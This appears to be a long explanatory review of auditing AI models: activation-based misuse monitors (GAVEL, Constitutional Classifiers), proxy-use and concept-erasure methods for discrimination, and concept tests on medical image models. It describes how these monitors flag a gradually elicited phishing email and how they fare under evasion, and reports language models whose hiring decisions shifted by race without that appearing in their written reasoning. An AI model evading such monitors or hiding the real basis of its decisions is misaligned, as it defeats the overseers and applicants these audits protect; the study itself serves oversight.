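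create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

Consider an invented conversation in which a user gradually gets an assistant to write a fake bank email. If the detector makes no mistakes, the entries change as follows:

| What the assistant writes | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how banks warn customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
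| A draft email about a blocked card | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| A line telling the reader to click a link | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fires |
| A form asking for a date of birth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fires |

The rule does not fire on the draft email alone, but it does once the assistant adds the instruction to click. An auditor can then see which tokens triggered it, whereas a single detector for "phishing" would give only a score.

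But harmless conversations can produce the same entries. A charity newsletter with a donation link contains both created content and an instruction to click. If the window covers the whole conversation, the two elements can come from unrelated requests. A user could ask for a birthday poem and, twenty minutes later, for help with a router, and the rule would fire when the assistant wrote "click Settings".

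The translation from words to formula also went slightly wrong. Rozenfeld and colleagues' readable version of the rule mentions instructions to "grant", which in their vocabulary means giving permission or access. The formula instead uses "provide", which means giving information. An email that asks its victim only to approve a login request would match the readable version but might not match the formula. The readable version also treats personal information as an instruction, whereas the list of elements has it as a topic, so a bank's customers discussing their own dates of birth would match that element.

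### How well the rules performed

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racism, election propaganda and tax scams. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations for each, 50 of which were used to set thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. On the Mistral-7B model, the rules had an average AUC of 0.99 and flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category.

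For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the same kind of activations to recognise the nine categories directly. It had an average AUC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the related harmless conversations overall, but 35% of those related to phishing. Splitting phishing into elements clearly helped reduce these false positives.

The advantage disappeared on everyday material. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instructional chats, and 0.8% from a collection of everyday dialogues. The category classifier flagged 3% of the UltraChat conversations and none of the everyday dialogues. A service with a million conversations like UltraChat's would get 88,000 GAVEL alarms, nearly all of them false. Some of these could come from combinations such as a poem and a router, since instructional chats often involve both writing and directions.

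The false-positive rates also varied with the set-up. The rule against e-commerce scams had a rate of 0% in the main comparison, but 4% and 14% in other tests in the paper.

### What the elections rule covers

The elections category is meant to catch propaganda, but its rule is only "create content AND electoral politics". The definition of electoral politics includes elections, parties, candidates, campaign activity and partisan viewpoints, and the definition of content includes posts, articles and reports. Because the rule doesn't require the text to take a side, it also matches a neutral news report on turnout, a school worksheet on how to register to vote, or a balanced summary of two manifestos.

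This rule might suit a company that wanted to ban all election material, but not one that wanted to ban only propaganda. The rule for tax scams has the same weakness. It combines threats with taxation, and the definition of a threat includes legal and tax consequences, so a genuine reminder about the penalty for filing late could match.

Yet GAVEL flagged only 1 to 2% of the harmless election dialogues. A comparison with GPT-4 may explain part of this. Judging the dialogues' text, GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless ones when given the rule definitions and none without them. GPT-4 may have applied the definitions clumsily, but a careful reader would also flag neutral articles if the rule covered them. GAVEL's detector probably responds to something narrower than the words "create content" and "electoral politics", and in this test the mismatch helped it avoid false alarms. If so, the operationalization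 gap lies both between the policy and the rule and between the rule and the detector. An auditor who relied on the readable formula would misjudge what the system flags.

GAVEL comes with a tool that writes both elements and rules. A user describes a situation and the behaviour to prevent, and language models propose a rule, identify any missing elements and generate examples for them. Another model checks the results, and the tool generates conversations for testing the new rule. With this tool, language models would make most of the decisions that the triage example gave to clinicians and policy authors. A misreading of the policy could enter both the rule and its test, in which case the rule would pass. Blind translation of the rule back into English would be a simple safeguard, because a mistake such as "Flags any article that mentions an election" is easy to recognise.

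### One generator for training and testing

GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training examples and its test dialogues. If GPT-4.1 produces only a narrow range of threats, the detector will learn that range and then pass a test drawn from it. A real scammer's threats might look quite different. The AxBench word counts show how well a classifier can perform using only patterns in a generator's wording.

Some evidence from GAVEL counts against this simple explanation. GPT-4.1 also wrote the harmless conversations, so its general style can't separate them from the harmful ones. The activations came from revisions by the model under study, which made the training data somewhat less dependent on GPT-4.1's wording. The training examples were in English, but the rules detected 86 to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, which a detector that had learned only English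 vocabulary could not do. GAVEL's detector could still have learned GPT-4.1's typical scenarios, which might well remain after translation.

Rozenfeld and colleagues used the automatic tool to write rules for three existing collections, which give a better test because the data came from elsewhere. The rules detected 97% of the political risks in the first collection and 91% of one kind of hate speech and 98% of another in the second, but only 76% of the phishing requests in the third. They don't report false-positive rates for these tests, which matter because a rule that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

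Autoencoder features may not solve the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts on data unlike their training data and reports that these features also pick up dataset shortcuts.

### Written rules in production systems

Anthropic has gone more directly from written rules to an activation classifier. Its Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on synthetic exchanges based on this constitution. They then trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

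Each label applies to a whole exchange, which creates a difficulty for a probe that has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges may open with the same innocent sentences and only later diverge. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position *t* a weight that grows with its averaged score *z*ₜ:

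weight of *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

For three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Training then depends mostly on the passage that scores as most harmful, and the probe can score the opening as harmless.

One of the text classifiers labeled the probe's training data, although the synthetic labels worked about equally well. A sentence in the constitution shapes some synthetic exchanges, which are used to train a classifier, which then labels the data for the probe. Unlike GAVEL, this method has no intermediate list of elements. When the probe flags an exchange, its score doesn't show which clause of the constitution is at issue, and changing the constitution requires new data and new training.

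In practice, the probe selects traffic for a second classifier that reads the text. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05%. The 5.5% is not far from GAVEL's 8.8% on UltraChat, though the traffic and the rules differ. Anthropic can set a loose threshold for the probe because the combined score determines what is flagged. The probe takes almost no compute to run, and its mistakes differ enough from the text classifier's that the two work better together than either does alone. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, perhaps because it responds partly to the subject and not just to the danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar classifiers developed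 by Google.

### Presence is not influence

These systems detect what a conversation contains or what a model is doing in it. That suits a rule against writing phishing emails, because the rule forbids the email itself. GPT-4, reading only the text, did about as well as GAVEL on most of the nine categories when nobody was trying to evade detection, but GAVEL held up better against several kinds of deliberate evasion.

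GAVEL comes closest to detecting a hidden reason in a test on medical advice that secretly promotes a particular service. The rule requires a healthcare topic, signs of deception or promotion, and signs of trust-building or role play. It caught 73% of the harmful conversations with 1% false positives, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives. So the activations seem to contain information that a reader of the text tends to miss. But the rule detects only that these elements occur in the same conversation, and Rozenfeld and colleagues did not remove the promotional element to see whether the advice changed.

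That omission matters when a requirement is about how a model decides. Suppose a hospital wrote the rule "rank patient AND insurance status" for its triage model. If every record has an insurance field, the rule might fire for all 1,000 patients, even though insurance affected only 40 decisions in the earlier example. Like a probe, the rule would show only that the model encodes insurance status.

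An auditor could try intervening with the detector's direction but, as with Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe, good detection doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding each direction to the activations and rating, from 0 to 2, how well the model's answers included the concept while staying fluent and relevant. Plain prompting scored 0.894. The difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, although they had been equally good at detection. The feature chosen by its label scored 0.165 and the feature chosen with training examples 0.157, although the first had been a far worse detector.

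## The requirement not to use a protected attribute

An employer screens applicants for a computing job with a language model, and company policy forbids the model to use an applicant's sex. The word "use" could mean at least four things here:

| Reading | The model complies if |
|---|---|
| Input | Nobody gives it the applicant's sex |
| Encoding | Nobody can read the applicant's sex from its activations |
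| Effect | Changing the applicant's sex, and nothing else, never changes its decision |
| Proxy | No internal quantity that closely tracks sex influences its decision |

Suppose an applicant called Emily captained a women's rowing team and later took a three-year career break. Deleting her name and pronouns doesn't fully satisfy the input reading, because the rowing team reveals her sex. Almost any language model would fail the encoding reading, because models usually encode sex when they process names and pronouns. To check the effect reading, a tester could change Emily to Edward and the women's team to a men's team. Even if the decision stays the same, the model might deduct points for career breaks, which more women than men take, and only the proxy reading covers that.

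*PopResume* (2026) makes the related criticism that tests that swap names can reveal a disparity but not the causal path that produces it. Swapping names also breaks the natural links between sex and the rest of a résumé. For example, Edward now has a career break, which is less common among real men.

### What anti-discrimination law forbids

US employment law has two standards, which correspond only loosely to these readings. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 2008). Lawyers call this *disparate treatment*. This standard is closest to the effect reading because it depends on whether the person's race or sex made a difference. An employer who deliberately chose a proxy to keep women out would also be treating them differently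 because of their sex.

*Disparate impact* concerns outcomes. An employer can be liable for a neutral-looking rule that excludes one group much more than another, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the job requires the rule. The Supreme Court read Title VII this way in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the standard into the statute in 1991.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the disparate-impact rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The office would accept unequal outcomes only as strong evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). But the opinion doesn't change Title VII or stop private lawsuits, according to Zheliabovskii's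 *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the disparate-impact standard works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Law360's *High Court To Weigh Disparate Impact* reports that a disparate-impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court.

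EU law makes a similar distinction. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

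None of these standards depends on whether a model encodes race or sex. For disparate impact and indirect discrimination, an auditor would start with outcomes and look inside the model mainly to find the cause. Internal checks matter more for disparate treatment, and for the US credit rules, which have no effects test. Even in those cases, the statutes don't specify how closely a quantity must correlate with race before relying on it counts as relying on race.

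### Proxies that overall outcomes can hide

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) formally defines the proxy reading. Its examples concern a retailer that advertises baby products. In the clearest case, the retailer takes customers' pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription records. It could also infer pregnancy from purchases such as prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion. Or it could select customers by a mix of products that has no association with pregnancy, such as vitamins and camping gear. The definition doesn't count this last case as use of pregnancy status, even though the retailer could have inferred pregnancy from the same shopping history.

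A retailer can also mask what it is doing by sending baby adverts to some people who aren't pregnant and rarely look at adverts. Suppose half of pregnant customers and half of other customers look at adverts. The retailer sends baby adverts to the pregnant customers who look at adverts and to the other customers who don't. Half of each group then receives the adverts, so the overall rates show no association with pregnancy, but only pregnant customers see them. A tester could find the pattern, but would have to think of separating customers who look at adverts from those who don't. Someone reading the program would find the step that sorts customers by their purchases.

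An auditor splits a program into one piece, *p*₁, and the rest, *p*₂, which takes the result of *p*₁ as an input. The program has *proxy use* of a protected attribute if, for some such split, the result of *p*₁ is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the program's output. This *p*₁ is called the witness.

A proxy and the protected attribute must predict each other. A full postcode may predict someone's race, but race doesn't predict the full postcode, so the postcode is a weak proxy. If the final digit alone predicts race and the program uses only that digit, the digit is the proxy. Without this condition, nearly every model would fail the check, because its combined inputs can predict almost any attribute.

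For a piece with result *x* and a protected attribute *z*, the strength of the association is

association(*x*, *z*) = 1 − [H(*x* | *z*) + H(*z* | *x*)] / H(*x*, *z*)

Here H(*x* | *z*) is the uncertainty about *x*, in bits, that remains once *z* is known, and H(*x*, *z*) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Swapping the labels, so that 1 means "man" instead of "woman", does not change the result.

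To measure influence, the auditor draws two people *A* and *B* at random and gives the rest of the program *A*'s data with *B*'s result for the suspect piece:

influence(*p*₁) = Pr[ *p*₂(*A*, *p*₁(*A*)) ≠ *p*₂(*A*, *p*₁(*B*)) ]

Influence is the share of decisions that change. The auditor sets thresholds for association (ε) and influence (δ), and a piece that reaches both counts as proxy use.

The detection algorithm tries every piece. In a program that approves an applicant when *x* + *y* ≤ 0, the pieces include *x*, *y*, their sum and the whole comparison. For longer sums, it also tries groups of terms, such as the first and third, so the number of pieces in a linear model grows exponentially with the number of terms. Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every piece that meets their definition. It can still miss a proxy spread over many separate pieces, each with too little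 influence to reach the threshold.

### A verdict that depends on the threshold

A hypothetical screening program has a yes-or-no step, *u*, that matches the applicant's sex 90% of the time. Half the applicants are women, and *u* is on for half of all applicants. The program approves an applicant if *u* is off and another step, *v*, is on. Step *v* is on for half the applicants, regardless of their sex or the value of *u*.

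Once the applicant's sex is known, the remaining uncertainty about *u* is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

The uncertainty about sex once *u* is known is the same. Sex alone carries 1 bit, so the pair carries 1.469 bits, and

association = 1 − (0.469 + 0.469) / 1.469 ≈ 0.36

Replacing one applicant's *u* with another's changes *u* half the time. The change affects the decision only if *v* is on, which is also true half the time, so the influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

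If the influence threshold is 0.1, the program fails with an association threshold of 0.3 and passes with 0.5. For two balanced yes-or-no quantities, an association of 0.3 corresponds to about 88% agreement and 0.5 to about 94%, so 0.5 is a much looser limit than it sounds. If *u* tends to be on for women, this program approves 5% of women and 45% of men, and an auditor using the 0.5 threshold would still pass it.

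If the program instead approves applicants when exactly one of *u* and *v* is on, it approves half the women and half the men. The association of *u* with sex is still 0.36, but the influence of *u* doubles to 0.5 because changing it now always changes the decision. As with the masked retailer, comparing approval rates would not reveal the program's use of *u*.

### Identical decisions, different verdicts

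It might seem that two programs which always make the same decisions should get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction. They list four properties that a definition of proxy use ought to have:

- A model uses the attribute if it takes the attribute as an input and its output depends on it.
- If a model uses the attribute, replacing one of its inputs with a perfect prediction from its other inputs doesn't end the use.
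- Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute doesn't use it.

No definition that considers only a model's output for each input can have all four. The proof uses three yes-or-no quantities. Let *z* be the applicant's sex and *x* a fair coin flip, each coded 0 or 1. Let *y* be 1 if *x* and *z* differ and 0 if they match. Each quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any two are independent.

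By the first property, a model that receives *y* and *z* and outputs 1 when they differ uses sex. By the third property, it still uses sex if we add an input *x* that it ignores. By the second property, it still uses sex if it then calculates *y* from *x* and *z* instead of receiving *y*. But the sex now cancels out, so the output always equals the coin flip *x*. For example, *x* = 1 and *z* = 1 give *y* = 0, which differs from *z*, so the output is 1. Since *z* no longer affects the output, the third property lets us remove it. The resulting model only copies a coin flip, yet the first three properties imply that it uses sex, which the fourth property rules out.

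Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the verdict depend on how the program is written. A program that looks up the applicant's sex and then cancels it out has proxy use, while one that copies the coin flip doesn't. This is a drawback because every applicant would get the same decision from either program, though an employer might still want to know why the first one looks up sex at all.

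### A person rules on each witness

Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether a program has broken the requirement. In Datta and colleagues' definition, a person examines each witness and decides whether that use is appropriate, and the program violates the requirement only if the answer is no. They played this role themselves in several simulated cases:

| What the model predicts | Protected information | Witness | Judgement |
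|---|---|---|---|
| Poor school grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable, as study time is relevant to grades |
| Use of contraception | Religion | Below-average education | Possibly objectionable |
| Having a student loan | Health | Number of children | Possibly objectionable |
| Having a credit card | Health | Income of at most 33,315 | Acceptable for credit advertising |

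A fixed rule against proxies would have treated all four alike. The judge can allow for relevance, much as disparate-impact law allows for the needs of a job, but two judges may disagree about what is relevant.

Another experiment shows why deleting an input is often not enough. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from about 48,000 census records that omitted marital status. The tree relied on relationship status, which held nearly the same information. After they removed that column and retrained, the new tree contained a different proxy, a combination of age, sex and capital losses whose association and influence were each about 0.1. They repaired the tree by replacing part of it with a constant, which left most of it unchanged.

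They also inserted artificial proxies for alcohol use into a model that predicted grades. The algorithm found them all, and repair reduced accuracy in proportion to the proxy's influence. A companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same method to discrimination.

These tests need data on the protected attribute. An employer that has never recorded applicants' race can't measure how strongly anything is associated with it. Datta and colleagues suggest that the auditor may have to infer the attribute first, which they consider justified because the purpose is different. They also assume that the company cooperates and doesn't try to evade detection.

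### Language models have no fixed pieces

Datta and colleagues left deep networks to future work, partly because a network written out in their programming language would be far too long. Another obstacle is that an auditor can divide a list of activations in endlessly many ways, whereas the text of a program determines which pieces to try.

Suppose a language model makes the decision in the earlier example and holds *u* and *v* as two numbers in its activations. It approves an applicant when *u* is off and *v* is on, or in other words when *v* − *u* = 1. An auditor could therefore examine *u*, or could treat the difference *v* − *u* as the step that decides:

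| Direction examined | Association with sex | Influence | Verdict with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0.36 | 0.25 | Fail |
| *v* − *u* | 0.12 | 0.375 | Pass |

The difference is less closely associated with sex because it also contains *v*, which is unrelated to sex. Both directions are equally real, and nothing in the model determines which one is right to test.

Searching every direction would catch *u*, but it could also produce false alarms. A model might have one direction that encodes sex but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but is unrelated to sex. A mixture of the two would track sex. Swapping a man's value on the mixture for a woman's would also change the value along the second direction, which might change the decision. The mixture would then meet both thresholds even though the model ignores sex.

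The human judge's job is also harder. Anyone can consider whether study time is a fair basis for predicting grades, but someone has to interpret a direction before anyone can judge whether using it is fair. The judge would therefore be evaluating that interpretation as much as the model.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

A developer who can't be sure which direction matters might try to remove the attribute from the activations altogether. This aims at the encoding reading. Older methods deleted one probe direction after another, as in amnesic probing. In 2023, *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula. For an activation *h* with mean μ and covariance Σ, the edited activation is

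*h*′ = *h* − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (*h* − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activation and rescales it so that every direction has the same spread. P then picks out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and Σ^½ restores the original scale before the subtraction. After the edit, both groups have the same average activation, and no smaller edit of its kind achieves this. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations are already centred and rescaled, the method amounts to subtracting one direction.

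If the groups have equal average activations, no weighted sum of the activations predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. This is guaranteed only for weighted sums, and only on the data used to calculate the edit. If all the women have a value of 0 in some direction and the men are split evenly between −1 and 1, the averages are equal, but a predictor that ignores the sign can tell the groups apart perfectly. Later layers of a language model can compute more than weighted sums, so they might recover the attribute in the same way.

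Erasure can also damage information that the employer is entitled to use. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants hold a relevant certificate, and the activations contain only a 1 or 0 for whether the applicant holds it. The average is then 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. Linear erasure has to make these averages equal, and with just one number it can do so only by giving everyone the same value. This removes the information about who holds the certificate, even though the model never encoded sex separately.

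If the activations also contain a number for sex, LEACE can keep the certificate but has to adjust it:

| Applicant | Certificate before | Certificate after |
|---|---|---|
| Man with the certificate | 1 | 0.9 |
| Woman with the certificate | 1 | 1.1 |
| Man without it | 0 | −0.1 |
| Woman without it | 0 | 0.1 |

Men and women now both average 0.5, so a probe trained on all applicants doesn't detect sex. But among applicants with the certificate, the number perfectly predicts sex. An employer who shortlisted everyone above 1 would take the women with certificates and none of the men.

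He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this dilemma always arises when the attribute and the task label are both yes-or-no and are associated with each other. Erasing the attribute across the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label. They tested this with four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. After LEACE, the attribute remained partly readable within these groups in all four models. In chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

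Their alternative equalises averages separately within each group that shares a task label. In the certificate example, it would compare certified men with certified women, and uncertified men with uncertified women, and leave the certificate alone. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Because more men hold the certificate, the edited activations still reveal something about sex, but only what the certificate itself reveals. This approach is closer to disparate treatment, where the natural comparison is between equally qualified people. Someone still has to decide which qualifications are legitimate before calculating the edit.

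### Race and gender directions in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this kind of edit on language models that screened résumés. They gave each of 111 real résumés for IT jobs different names to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

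Then they added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning.

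To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks took the difference of means between the groups on a separate, artificial set of hiring and credit scenarios, and rescaled it to get a direction *w* of length 1. At every layer and token, they then moved each activation to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* − *b*) *w*

For example, if the groups averaged 2 and 6 along the direction, everyone would get a value of 4. Setting the value to 0 instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

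After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when candidates had no racially associated names and the résumé mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Editing with a race direction learned from other data reduced that preference. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but this is still reasonable evidence that the direction captures more than a list of names.

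Changing the activations changed the decisions, which is evidence that these models used race and gender. The small size of the remaining gaps is weaker evidence that the models have stopped using them, because the tests covered only certain companies, prompts and résumés, and gaps had already appeared once when the prompts became more realistic.

The edit had side effects as well. The table gives the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts, and the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

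| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rate mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest gap between groups that they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, and closing it by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would increase the overall rate by only 7.5 points. The edit must have changed something else that affects hiring decisions, perhaps how strict the model is. A check that used only simple prompts would have missed this, because no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points with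 those prompts.

### When the outcomes are already equal

Some models treat groups equally but still have a direction in their activations that could change their decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved about 27% of each group and decided differently on the two applications in only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the paired activations grew through the layers until just before the last one.

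The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white-associated names, which pushed the activations towards the average for Black-associated names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing the activations for approved applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry ran the other way, and in Llama 3.1 8B the method didn't reliably change decisions.

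Whether Gemma counts as using race therefore depends on how large a change the auditor makes. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so 40 copies of it came to about 40%, far more than a change of name would ever produce. Datta and colleagues' influence measure substitutes only values that occur among real applicants. A test limited in that way would probably find very little influence, since swapping names changed so few decisions. The large change shows that the model could discriminate if something moved its activations far enough, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that it discriminates now.

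Tripathy and Buckmann also tried differences between names associated with the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were much smaller, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the direction's meaning from the effect of the size of the change. They also searched sparse autoencoder features at four layers and found none that clearly represented race.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an "expertise" direction that altered hiring decisions when the researchers strengthened or weakened it. It concluded that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions that models encode. Under the effect reading, encoding such distinctions is not in itself a violation, though an auditor might still want to know how the model's representation of expertise varies by race.

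### Which attribute, and which version of the model

The direction of bias has changed from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Title VII forbids preferences in either direction, so an auditor has to test for both and repeat the tests when the employer updates the model.

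Removing race and gender directions also leaves a model able to use other protected attributes, such as disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 occupations. Models given alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

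Wang and colleagues measured how alignment training had shifted each attribute's contribution to the hiring decision in one model, Olmo-3 32B. By the final layer, the shift was +0.440 for being Black and +0.267 for being female, but −0.083 for being disabled. An edit that removed only the race and gender directions could bring the race and gender gaps close to zero and leave the penalty for disability in place.

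## The requirement to rely on clinical criteria

Suppose a hospital requires its skin-cancer model to judge moles by the criteria that dermatologists use. One clear violation is enough to show that a model breaks a ban on using the patient's sex, but showing that a model meets the hospital's requirement takes more than one piece of evidence. The model might use a mole's colour but ignore its border, or count a ragged border as evidence against cancer. The auditor has to show that the model encodes every criterion and uses it, and that each criterion shifts the decision in the medically correct direction. On a strict reading, nothing else may affect the decision.

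For a criterion *c*, let *d*(*c*) be the average change in the model's melanoma score when an auditor adds *c* to the activations of cases that lack it. Let *m*(*c*) be +1 if doctors treat *c* as a sign of melanoma and −1 if they treat it as a sign of something harmless, and let ε be the size of the change that a random direction produces. The requirement then becomes

*m*(*c*) · *d*(*c*) > ε for every criterion *c* on the list

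and, on the strict reading, also

|*d*(*b*)| ≤ ε for everything *b* that is not on the list

The list has no separate test for encoding, because the auditor has to find *c* in the activations before adding *c*. The chance of an error also grows with the number of tests. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model, the model will pass all of ten tests only about 60% of the time.

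### An early test on eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina, and doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage) by looking for particular kinds of damage in photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether a grading model used the same evidence. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), needs one set of photographs that show a concept, such as scars from laser treatment, and another set chosen at random. A probe trained to tell the two sets apart gives a direction *v* for the concept. The researchers then calculate how the model's score for a grade, *h*, would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

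*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation for photograph *x*, and ∇*h* lists how fast the model's score for the grade rises with each number in that activation. The TCAV score is the share of photographs of that grade for which *S* is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that the concept nearly always raises the model's score for the grade, and one near 0 means that the concept nearly always lowers it.

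TCAV therefore measures the direction of a concept's effect on the model's output, but not its size. If laser scars raise the output very slightly in all of 100 photographs, they get a TCAV score of 1. If bleeding raises the output sharply in 70 and lowers it slightly in 30, it gets 0.7, although it may affect the output far more.

For grade 4, the results agreed with medical practice. The relevant concepts, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists as laser scars, bleeding, and new vessels with fibrous tissue, scored high, and venous beading, which doesn't indicate that grade, scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor advising the researchers wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. They are a genuine clinical sign, but the model used them for the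 wrong grade. A criterion that only required the model to use aneurysms would have missed this error.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, printed in the image, then tested them on pictures without captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at maps of the important pixels identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

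A concept's direction depends partly on the random photographs, so Kim and colleagues typically trained it 500 times and discarded concepts with inconsistent results. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 sets of contrasting photographs per concept for the same reason. Repetition doesn't solve the problems described in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which found that these directions can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where something appears in the image. For example, a direction learned from bleeding at the centre of the retina might miss bleeding at the edge.

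### Giving every neuron a place among words

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) audited an image classifier that sorts magnified photographs of skin into melanoma and "other". They started with the model's neurons and looked for words that matched them, whereas TCAV is used to test a model for a concept chosen in advance.

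For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the 20 test images that activate it most and crops each one to the part that activates the neuron. It passes the crops to a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. CLIP models turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, with a picture's list close to that of text that describes it. The average of the lists for a neuron's 20 crops is the neuron's position, ϑₖ, and CLIP gives any written phrase a position in the same space.

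The auditor writes one list of valid phrases and one of spurious phrases. A neuron's valid score depends on the phrase that fits it best:

*a*ₖ(valid) = max over valid phrases *v* of [cos(ϑᵥ, ϑₖ) − cos(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

The cosine is 1 when two positions lie in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. ϑ₀ is the position of an empty text. The spurious score uses the same formula with the other list. Suppose a neuron's highest cosine is 0.31 on the valid list, with "ragged border", and 0.18 on the spurious list, with "ruler", and its cosine with the empty text is 0.20. Its valid score is 0.11 and its spurious score is −0.02, so it appears to respond to something a dermatologist would accept.

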